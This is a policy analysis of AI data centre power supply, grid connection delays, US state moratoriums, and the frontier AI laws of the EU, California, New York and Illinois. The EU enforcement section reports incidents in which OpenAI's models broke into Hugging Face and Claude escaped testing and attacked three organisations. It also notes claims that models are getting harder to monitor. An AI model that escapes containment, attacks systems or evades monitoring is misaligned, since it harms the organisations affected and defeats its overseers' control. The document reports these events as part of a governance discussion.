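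The largest sites now need roughly one gigawatt of power, about as much as a typical nuclear plant produces. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking put SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee first, at about 946 megawatts. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.1 gigawatts for Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, would put that site ahead, so the order depends on the date of the estimate and on whether the ranking uses power or computing capacity. In Abilene, Texas, Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings of OpenAI's Stargate campus by September. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, reports that Epoch AI converts those six buildings to 618 megawatts. If the last two are the same size, the whole campus will need about 820 megawatts.

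At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, one gigawatt runs about 700,000 H100s, which could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in three weeks. Europe has no data centre on this scale. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, all its major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than the New Carlisle site.

### Why waiting costs more than electricity

Time to power is how long a planned data centre waits before it has the electricity to run. To find out how much it matters, Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a new 100-megawatt data centre and applied it to ten countries. In the United States, such a site would be worth about $10 billion over its life. They then changed one condition at a time:

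| Change to the American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20% import duty on servers, 60% of it passed on to the buyer | $172 million |
| Hot climate, which raises cooling costs | $60 million |

A year's delay therefore costs more than a doubling of the electricity price. The reason is that electricity is a small expense next to what the chips earn. The model puts American power at 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a site that draws 100 megawatts without a break pays roughly

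100,000 kilowatts × 730 hours × $0.075 ≈ $5.5 million a month.

At full capacity the same site takes in nearly $200 million a month, so one month's revenue pays for about three years of electricity. A year's delay costs the owner $543 million rather than the full $2.4 billion of a year's sales, because a late site still earns that revenue eventually. The owner loses money because later revenue is worth less and some capital earns nothing in the meantime. A developer racing competitors to its next model loses more, since it also has less compute for research and training during the wait.

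These results depend heavily on what the chips earn. The model assumes that customers rent each of Nvidia's GB200 chips at $10 an hour and use 70% of the available time, over a twelve-year life with a terminal value at the end. Raising revenue by 5% increases the site's value by about 8.5%, whereas building in the United Arab Emirates instead of the United States adds about 3.5%. If rental prices fell sharply, the electricity price would matter more and delay would matter less. The estimated cost of delay is also oddly uneven, at $353 million for the first six months, $190 million for the next six and $334 million for the six after that. The finding that delay matters more than electricity is therefore more believable than the exact dollar amounts.

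Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that 100 megawatts is no longer enough for frontier training. If losses from delay grew in proportion to a site's size, a one-gigawatt site would lose more than $5 billion from a year's delay. That helps explain why developers will pay more for power they can get soon.

### How quickly countries connect a site

The same study estimates how long a project takes from approval to first operation. The clock starts when the project has its main permits and a confirmed source of power. The estimates average sites that wait for the grid with sites that start on their own gas turbines, so they are shorter than the waits for a grid connection alone, which the study takes from the International Energy Agency and local reporting:

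| Country | Approval to first operation | Wait for a grid connection |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 months | not given |
| United States | 24 months | 1–3 years; up to 7 in Northern Virginia |
| United Kingdom | 34 months | 5–7 years |
| South Korea | 40 months | not given |
| Germany | 42 months | up to 7 years |
| Netherlands | not given | up to 10 years |

The estimates assume a favourable location within each country, such as Texas rather than Massachusetts, and leave out early planning and land permits, so they are optimistic for an average American site. In Abilene, OpenAI had the first 147 megawatts running after 13 months.

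Grid connections in **Europe** are slow mainly because the grids are full and new lines take years to build. Some developers have reportedly turned from Germany to Belgium because of the wait. France has set aside sites where much of the preparation is done. In the United Kingdom, a connection takes about three years in Scotland and five or more elsewhere. The European Commission plans large shared computing sites, which it calls AI gigafactories. It received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, but a year later nobody had begun construction.

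The **United States** is short of large transformers, which change electricity from one voltage to another and take more than two years to arrive, sometimes five. In recent years, new power plants have typically waited five years to join the grid after applying. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think American timelines would look more like Germany's if developers couldn't generate power on site.

**China** isn't in the model, and there is little public evidence about how fast its data centres get connected. But it produced about a third as much electricity as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024. Its government can also override local opposition to a project. Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that China has enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2,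 which supports the view that China is short of chips rather than electricity.

**The Gulf** was the fastest region for building data centres before the 2026 war. Officials in the United Arab Emirates can tell state-owned utilities to put a data centre first, whereas an American project may involve several utilities, a grid operator, landowners and local governments. The default estimate gives the Emirati site a 3.5% advantage but doesn't account for the war. Since the war began, an Iranian drone has struck an Amazon data centre, Iran's military has threatened OpenAI's Stargate site in Abu Dhabi, and shipping through Emirati ports has suffered. One estimate put the price of $100 million of war insurance at $5 million, nineteen times the pre-war price.

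With a six-month delay and modest extra costs, the Emirati site falls 1.7% below the American one. In a longer war, with a one-year delay and higher insurance and shipping costs, it falls 7.8% below and drops to sixth of the ten countries. A delay of a year and a half without those costs would leave it fourth, so they seem to hurt the site at least as much as the delay does. The conflict spread to the Red Sea in July, after the study appeared in June, which makes the longer scenario more relevant. Epoch AI judged in April that a long crisis could slow data centres and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but probably wouldn't derail the overall growth of compute.

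### Who approves a large American site

A developer that wants to build a large site in the United States needs the consent of several authorities:

| Approval | Who usually grants it | What they examine |
|---|---|---|
| Land use | City or county | Zoning, buildings, effects on neighbours |
| Air permit, for turbines and many backup generators | State environmental agency | Emissions |
| Grid connection | Utility, with studies by the grid operator | Whether power lines and plants can serve the site |
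| Tariff (here, the prices and terms of service) | State utility commission for retail supply; a federal commission for transmission | Whether prices are fair and who pays for upgrades |

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves the rates and terms for transmission, the long-distance part of the grid. States decide where a site may go, how it buys retail electricity and how retail customers share the costs. Most of Texas is outside this arrangement because its grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), isn't one of the six regional operators under FERC's jurisdiction.

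At the beginning of December 2026 there was no national rule on connecting "large loads", the industry's term for customers such as data centres. The Energy Department had asked for one in October 2025, but on 18 June 2026 FERC instead ordered each of the six operators to justify its existing rules or propose changes. According to McGuireWoods' *FERC Issues Section 206 Show Cause Orders* (2026), FERC's chair thought separate orders would be quicker than a national rulemaking. FERC has kept the national proceeding open and could still return to it.

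Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes grid operators' differing proposals for connecting large customers. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest and East, wants to study power plants and large customers together in a 12-month cycle. It would connect some customers sooner if they agree to cut their use within five minutes of being told to. A customer that failed to do so once would lose the service for 120 days, and a second failure would end it. PJM has asked for several of its changes to take effect in March 2027. New England's operator would require customers who want guaranteed service to bring new power supply. In the central states, the Southwest Power Pool would let large customers run for up to seven years on a connection it can interrupt.

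National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026) reports that PJM's July 2026 auction for future capacity fell 6,831 megawatts short of what it needs. That shortfall is about six times the demand of New Carlisle. FERC has already rejected part of an earlier PJM plan, which would have made new large customers either line up additional generation or lose power first in a shortage. *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC found this intruded on the states' authority and appeared to be discriminatory. FERC did accept a register of large customers. David Rosner, a FERC commissioner, agreed that data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but said that state regulators have to make that rule, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago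 electricity customers*.

### What the states did in 2026

New York was the first state to halt permits for large data centres statewide. On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62, which stops the state's environmental agency from issuing discretionary permits for any data centre able to use 50 megawatts or more. The halt lasts until another state department finishes a general study of how data centres affect the grid, water, air and host communities. Cuddy & Feder's *New York's First in Nation Statewide Large Data Center Moratorium* (2026) places the study under the State Environmental Quality Review Act, which requires New York agencies to examine environmental effects before they approve a project.

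According to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), the order doesn't affect local permits or applications that the agency had declared complete before 14 July, and it exempts data centres used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research. MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* adds that the research exemption covers Empire AI, a computing consortium. The state's existing data centres, of which there are more than 130, can keep operating.

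Hochul expects the study to take about a year, which would end the halt around July 2027, but the order sets no deadline. The legislature had passed a stricter bill with a threshold of 20 megawatts and new electricity rates for data centres. She hadn't signed it by August, when negotiations were continuing. A developer that designs a 45-megawatt site to avoid the order could therefore still be covered by a later law.

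**Texas** followed with two separate pauses, which news reports have often confused. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott told ERCOT and the state's Public Utility Commission to audit every data centre seeking a grid connection. ERCOT stopped its first group study of large customers the same day. It also stopped giving final approval to switch on data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. On 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to halt permits for data centres until the audit was complete.

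According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, the environmental agency had resumed issuing permits by 16 November, after Abbott's office told it that ERCOT had collected the information on community impacts. As of 28 November, there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the pause on grid connections. ERCOT must deliver its reports by 10 December, and the commission plans to discuss them on 17 December.

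The grid pause rests legally on the governor's letter and on powers the agencies already had. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, requires customers of 75 megawatts or more to disclose information and accept power cuts in an emergency, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). They must also pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and prove that they control their site. Abbott justified the audit partly on the grounds that some data centres had not answered an official survey on water and power, Texas Lawbook reports. Troutman Pepper Locke expects the commission to ask the legislature for wider powers in 2027, which suggests that the commission finds its current powers too narrow.

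The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the audit covers tax breaks, power, water, ownership and effects on neighbours. ERCOT can also use it to find out which projects are real. Requests for connections had reached 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met. By September ERCOT had conditionally put 204 projects totalling 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 373 totalling 302.2 gigawatts from the first study.

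Texas policy may soon become stricter again. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January. She promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers write tougher rules, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in April 2026, before the governors of New York and Texas acted, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to Reason's *Greg Abbott Once Called Texas the 'Epicenter' of AI*. The moratorium therefore has no legal force. It would have had a firmer legal basis than the New York and Texas measures, since a legislature can create new powers while a governor has to work with existing ones.

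*‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) found that lawmakers in 15 states had introduced moratorium bills by July, but only Maine's and New York's had reached a governor. Dozens of towns and counties have passed their own moratoriums. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national pause on construction. Sanders's reasons include existential threats from AI, whereas Hochul and Abbott cited electricity bills, reliability, water and local communities. Opponents such as Representative Josh Gottheimer reply that a national pause would hand China the lead in AI.

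### Could an energy authority require a safety evaluation?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that countries which provide the infrastructure for training will have a substantial say over what safety evaluations developers must carry out. That is plausible for a national government or legislature, but it doesn't necessarily extend to the authorities that approve grid connections, which have only the powers a legislature gave them.

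If the Texas utility commission refused to let a developer have power until it tested whether its models help people make biological weapons, a court would ask what the test has to do with supplying electricity. Senate Bill 6 provides no obvious connection, since its conditions concern the site, the upgrades and power cuts in an emergency. A test for cyberattacks might be easier to justify, because a model that can break into a utility's control systems threatens the reliability of the grid. But refusing the connection would do little to reduce that risk, because the model would threaten the Texas grid just as much if someone trained it in Ohio.

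FERC would have similar difficulty. It refused to let PJM decide which customers lose power first, although that plan directly concerned the reliability of the power supply. A rule about how AI models behave would be further from FERC's work, and developers could call the rule discriminatory if it didn't apply to other customers with the same effect on the grid.

An environmental agency decides on air permits by looking at emissions. A turbine releases the same amount of nitrogen oxides whether it powers a dangerous model or a video service. New York's order is a partial exception because its exemptions depend on what data centres are used for. To exempt medical computing, officials must be able to ask what the computers will do. But that power is much narrower than the power to require model tests, and the order's reasons are still environmental and financial.

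Probably none of these authorities could demand a safety evaluation under its present powers. A legislature could change that, for example by making a grid connection depend on compliance with a state AI safety law. This would give the state a much stronger sanction than most fines, since a year without power costs even a 100-megawatt site half a billion dollars. Developers would probably sue, arguing that the state was using its grid to regulate models for the whole country, and Congress could override the law.

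Even with a clear legal basis, the condition would be awkward to apply. The company that requests the connection is often a builder or a cloud company, and the developer may sign its lease later. Texas's audit covers who owns a data centre, but not necessarily who will train there. A connection also lasts much longer than a training run. Over the twelve years in the Carnegie model, a site could host more than two dozen runs of the 145 days calculated earlier, so an evaluation before the first run would not cover the rest. The state would need to impose a continuing duty and find people who could judge the results, because utility commissions employ their engineers and economists for other purposes.

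A government could get further by offering faster reviews. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend them for projects that use clean energy, invest in the grid or make tax commitments, and point out that a government that can shorten the wait has a lot of freedom in what it asks for in return. It could ask for a safety evaluation, which would cost the developer far less than a six-month wait. A developer that agreed to this voluntarily would also have less reason to challenge it in court. But the requirement would bind only developers who wanted the faster route, and the state would have to write it into an enforceable contract.

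Energy authorities can also collect information that an AI regulator would want. PJM's new register will show where its largest customers are. A standard connection contract proposed in Texas would require data on water and energy use and let ERCOT and the commission verify it. A regulator could use these sources to find large sites without relying on satellite images, though neither would reveal what a developer is training.

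### How developers get around a refusal

A developer that can't build in New York can go to another state. But even in a favourable state, a project needs about two years from approval to first operation, so an owner who already has land and a place in the grid queue in New York may prefer to wait a year for the study. The pause will therefore affect where future projects are built more than it affects projects already well advanced. A welcoming state can change its policy, as Texas has, but so far the states haven't acted together.

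A developer can also use an existing site. New York's order and Texas's pauses apply to new projects and approvals, so a company that rents chips in an operating data centre can start a training run without asking any of these authorities for permission. This probably matters more than relocation in the short term, because frontier developers have contracts with several cloud companies.

The remaining option is behind-the-meter generation, in which a site makes its own electricity, usually with gas turbines, instead of drawing it from the public grid. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that this can let a site start operating a year or more sooner, although getting the equipment still takes one to two years. They cite xAI's Colossus site in Tennessee, which uses gas turbines with about 460 megawatts of capacity. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that would power about 330,000 H100s, enough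 to complete a Grok 4-sized training run in about six weeks. The real number would be lower, because a site without firm grid power needs spare turbines in case one breaks down.

A developer that runs its own turbines avoids the queue for the grid but still has to deal with the environmental agency and, in most places, local land-use rules. In Texas the agency resumed air permits in November while the grid pause apparently continued, so only data centres that did not need ERCOT's grid could go ahead. One of the first permits went to SpaceX for a $24 billion project at Starbase. Kern also mentions a Chevron plant that will supply Microsoft without any connection to the grid. Even during the earlier permit pause, the agency mailed preliminary approvals for three gas projects meant for data centres within days of Abbott's September letter, according to a report by two campaign groups. The agency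 said it then suspended the permits.

On-site power usually costs more than grid electricity, and the largest turbines take two to three years or longer to arrive. GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, says it has sold out through 2028. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider on-site power workable for hundreds of megawatts but difficult for several gigawatts, and most data centre operators want to switch to the grid later. When they do, grid operators can set terms. PJM proposes letting a customer connected to its grid subtract at most 50 megawatts of its own generation from the usage it pays for, with some exemptions. That would make large on-site plants less attractive unless the data centre stays off the grid entirely.

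### Why electricity is harder to withhold than chips

TSMC, ASML and the US government can each stop new chips from reaching a developer almost anywhere. No electricity supplier can block a developer so widely. ERCOT can refuse a connection in most of Texas, but it has no authority in Ohio or Abu Dhabi, and a developer it refuses can still buy and run its own gas turbines. A gas shortage in Taiwan, which depends on imports, would have an unusually wide effect because it would stop production of chips used worldwide.

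Electricity is also easier to withhold than chips because a data centre needs it continuously. A chip seller has little control after delivery, but a utility could stop a training run that is already under way. The developer could resume from a checkpoint elsewhere only if it found enough spare chips, and very few other sites in the world could host a run that needs a gigawatt. A utility that supplies one of the largest sites therefore has strong practical leverage over the developer's training there, but it has no lawful reason to use that leverage to influence how the model is trained.

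As with chips, governments could restrict the supply of equipment that makes and moves electricity. Makers of large turbines have years of orders to fill, most large transformers in the United States are imported, and many critical transformer parts come from China. A government that blocked those parts could slow new data centres in several countries at once. However, developers could still use smaller turbines or solar panels, and the block could not single out companies training frontier models.

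Governments gain more power over electricity when they decide for a whole country. The Emirati government can direct the utilities and controls land and permits, so a developer there has no friendlier state to move to. Congress could similarly remove the option of building in another state by passing the bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez. But the bill would only pause construction, so developers could go on training with the compute already in the United States, which is 72% of the world's AI compute.

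## Laws that place duties on frontier developers

Texas's grid operator can stop a training run but can't regulate how the developer trains its model. Texas has passed only a limited AI law, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes. The laws that place duties on frontier developers come from the EU, California, New York, Illinois and China. These governments usually can't send an inspector into the data centre because it is outside their borders, so they have to rely on the developer having offices in their territory or wanting to sell there.

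### Which models the laws cover

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, one large enough to affect the whole EU market, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California, New York and Illinois set their compute threshold at 10²⁶. In the earlier example, 100,000 H100s at 40% of peak perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, so the developer crosses the European threshold after

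10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days.

It crosses the American one after 29 days of a run that lasts 145.

A compute threshold suits legislators because a developer knows before training starts whether it will exceed the limit. But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it gets worse as training methods improve. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can therefore also designate a model below the threshold based on the model's capabilities or number of users, according to the Commission's guidance. The American states have no such power, and they reserve their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

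A developer near the limit also has some freedom in how it counts. Pretraining Reflection's Beam took only a third of the European threshold, but four weeks of reinforcement learning came on top. If a GB300 is about as fast as a B200, the company's 10,500 chips at full speed could have performed

10,500 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 2.42 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 5.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

Beam would have crossed the threshold if the chips averaged more than about 12% of that speed, and only Reflection knows whether they did. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that several campaign groups urged EU leaders in November 2026 to build the capacity to check such figures, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

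AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California act, defines a frontier model in almost the same way as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three American laws include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning when they add up the computing power used to train a model. They are mainly about catastrophic risk, the risk that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would do this by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or by escaping control.

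| Law | Trigger and who must comply | Main duties | Largest penalty | Ground of jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules (enforceable since 2 August 2026) | Over 10²⁵ FLOP or designation; companies that place the model on the EU market | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; removal from the market | Market access |
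| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Over 10²⁶ FLOP; heaviest duties above $500 million revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days, send summaries on internal use | $1 million per violation | None stated; in practice, offices or business in California |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Same as California | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; also a disclosure statement every two years | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Model developed, deployed or operating in New York |
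| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028) | Same as California | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; also a yearly disclosure statement and independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Developing, deploying or operating a model in Illinois, for the disclosure statement; otherwise none stated |
| China's Interim Measures on generative AI services (since August 2023) | No compute threshold; companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China | Use lawful training data, control content; security assessment and algorithm filing for services that can sway public opinion | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws | Service to users in mainland China |

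China's measures don't cover companies that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public. They don't affect a training run in Texas unless the developer wants to enter the Chinese market, and the leading American developers don't sell their chatbots there. The rest of this case therefore concerns the EU and the American states.

### What the EU can demand before a model is on sale

Suppose an American company starts the 145-day run in Texas and plans to sell the model in Europe. The AI Act requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or within two weeks of learning that it will. A company that has reserved 100,000 chips for five months already knows it will reach that threshold, so the notice is probably due before training starts. Even if the two weeks began only when the run reached the threshold, the notice would be due by about day 17. The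 company doesn't need the Commission's permission to train, and it can do so while the Commission reads the notice.

The company also has to prepare for release. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists the duties for all general-purpose models: technical documentation, information for companies that build the model into their products, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. A company with a systemic-risk model must also test it adversarially, assess and reduce its risks, and secure the model and the hardware that holds it. Because the company is foreign, it needs a legal representative in the EU.

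A developer can show that it meets these duties by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote in 2025. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. The code's safety chapter commits them to report each model's risks to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, by the time they release the model. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it meets them.

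It is less clear whether the Commission can demand access to a model while the company is still training or testing it. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, says that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and it places the duties on a "provider". Under the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101*, a provider develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market. A Commission official has also said that the EU won't apply the rules during testing. The company may well answer the Commission's questions at this stage because it wants a smooth release, but it would have a good argument for refusing to hand over the model.

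### What the EU can demand afterwards

Once the model is on sale in Europe, the Commission has power over its provider wherever the company is based. Since 2 August 2026 it can take the following steps:

1. *Request information.* The company must hand over documents and anything else the Commission needs to judge whether it complies. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a request has to state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers.
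2. *Evaluate the model.* If the answers are not enough, or the Commission suspects a systemic risk, its staff or outside experts can test the model themselves. They can ask for more than an ordinary customer's access, including the source code.
3. *Restrict it.* The Commission can ask the company to comply with the Act or reduce a risk. It can also ask it to limit the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
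4. *Fine the company.* The European Commission's *Article 101* gives four grounds: breaking the rules, mishandling an information request, ignoring a measure the Commission has asked for, and refusing access for an evaluation. The company must have acted intentionally or negligently.

The Commission must send its preliminary findings to the company and hear the company's reply before imposing a fine. The Court of Justice of the EU can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

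The maximum fine depends on the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, not on its European sales. If the company in Texas had a turnover of $20 billion, the limit would be

0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million,

or about 11 days of revenue. The €15 million alternative matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, because above that 3% is more. For comparison, California's maximum of $1 million is what this company takes in every 26 minutes, and the state would have to prove 600 separate violations to reach the European figure.

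A fine of $600 million would be slightly more than the $543 million that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt data centre. That is enough to make a company hire lawyers and testers, but it may not be enough to make it give up a lead over its competitors, especially since the actual fine must be proportionate to the violation and could be far lower. Removal from the European market is a more serious threat for a company with many customers there.

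### What the Commission has used so far

The Commission has publicly used only the mildest of these powers. Its AI Office sent the first binding requests for information on 29 August 2026, less than a month after it gained the power. According to Mondaq, one set concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. A second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies also received requests, so the EU is using access to its market to enforce its rules on developers on both sides of the US export controls.

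Security incidents in the summer raised harder questions. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the resulting inquiry raises doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The Commission asked both companies about the incidents in October and requested more information in November. Its spokesperson said the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

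Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that formal proceedings could begin in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The Commission says it has only requested information and is assessing the replies. It hasn't announced a fine, a compulsory evaluation or a market restriction under these rules, so nobody knows how quickly it could complete a case.

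### If the company refuses or stays away

If the company sells the model in Europe but won't let the Commission test it, the Commission can fine it for refusing, without proving that the model is dangerous. It can then restrict the model's sale. But the Commission has no police powers in Texas, so it can't seize a copy from the servers there. A company that keeps refusing will lose money and customers, but it can avoid showing the model to the AI Office. How much those losses matter to the company depends on how much business it has in Europe.

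The Commission has far less power if the company doesn't offer the model in the EU. The company is not a provider of that model under EU law, so the duties to notify, test and grant access don't apply to it. It can train the model to any size and sell it in America, or keep it for its own researchers. If a European business builds the model into a product even though the company clearly forbade its use in the EU, the Commission's guidelines treat that business as the provider. This protects European customers to some extent but gives the Commission no power over the training.

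Timing is a problem even when the company does sell in Europe. In the months between the end of training and the first sale, someone may steal the model, the model may break into other computers during a test, or the company may use it to help design the next one. Virkkunen says that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle, and the text partly supports this, since providers must assess risks that stem from development as well as from use. The Commission can therefore ask a company after release how it managed the model beforehand, but by then any theft or escape will already have happened.

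The Commission is trying to narrow this gap through interpretation. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says that the Act starts to apply if a model leaves its testing environment and affects the EU market, as the official believes happened with Hugging Face. This reading seems hard to justify for a model that nobody has released, because the Act refers to supplying a model for use in the course of a commercial activity, and a company whose model breaks out of a test hasn't supplied it to anyone. The Commission has a better case when the model is already on sale, because the company's duties apply even if the accident happened in its own laboratory. Newsit reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

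### Which laws reach internal use

The American state laws apply earlier than the EU's. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it begins training with the intention of using enough compute, whether or not it ever sells the result. In California, New York and Illinois, a large developer's safety framework must describe how it handles risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. A Texas company that uses its best model only internally could therefore owe reports to California but not to the EU.

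The three laws require developers to report, but none requires approval before a training run or lets an official stop one. A developer writes its own framework, and the state can penalise it for not following the framework but can't make it adopt a stricter one. New York came closest to restricting models directly. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and in March 2026 she signed a replacement much closer to California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The replacement omits the ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. Under the original law, they were $10 million for a first violation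 and $30 million for each later one.

New York forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The rule resembles a licence only in form, because the statement covers just the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the penalty for not having one is $1,000 a day. A company could ignore the requirement for a year at a cost of $365,000 plus unpaid fees.

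The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If a model breaks into another company's servers and nobody is hurt, the developer may not have to report it. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a greatly increased catastrophic risk. Lawyers could disagree about whether an attack like the one on Hugging Face fits that description.

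*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require an independent audit each year. In the Senate's version of the law, the auditor must have access to unredacted material and no financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). Auditors check compliance with the developer's own framework and the Act's reporting rules, so a developer with a weak framework could still pass.

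New York's RAISE Act does not cover companies that only host other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A cloud company that operates the chips for a training run in Texas may know more about the run than any state official, but the act does not require the company to report it.

### What the federal government requires

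The US government could regulate the run in Texas more directly than the EU or California could, because it has power over both the building and the company. In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an executive order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. For a time, the order required companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the security of the model's weights and the results of safety tests.

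The order also required reports from the owners of computing clusters with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s, the size of the cluster in the example. The order therefore covered data centres as well as developers, and applied before a model was finished. It required reports but did not set a safety standard. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and no equivalent federal duty has replaced it. By late November 2026, Congress didn't appear to have passed a statute that places safety duties on frontier developers, although companies had made promises in a voluntary White House accord.

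Trump and his allies in Congress have tried to override the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also threatened to withhold some federal funding from states. The law firm Alston & Bird expected a challenge from the administration within months. But an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. A court has to find that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or with federal law, and there is little federal law on frontier models.

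The threat doesn't seem to have discouraged the states much. Illinois passed its law half a year after Trump's order, and in November 2026 Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* still listed the RAISE Act with its January start date. The listing alone doesn't prove the law will survive, since a law can stay in the code after federal law overrides it.

State legislators have also prepared for federal rules. California's law does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and both California and New York let officials accept equivalent federal incident reporting in place of state reporting. The Senate's version of the Illinois law would accept a federal standard in place of the whole act, but only if that standard required independent audits. If Congress passed a strong safety law, developers would lose little by following one set of rules instead of several. If it cancelled the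 state duties without replacing them, the main binding rules for American developers would be the EU's, which apply too late to govern training.

Such a bare override became less likely in November, when the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres (Uuk, citing the Financial Times). The new Congress meets in January 2027, but Trump can veto any duties it passes, so the federal position may not change for some time.

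### How strong is market access?

Supporters of the EU's approach point out that a developer trains a frontier model once and sells it everywhere. If the developer tests the model for dangerous capabilities because Europe requires it, American and Indian customers benefit from the same tests. Making a separate, less carefully tested model for the rest of the world would cost far more than complying. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this spread of European standards through companies' own choices the Brussels effect.

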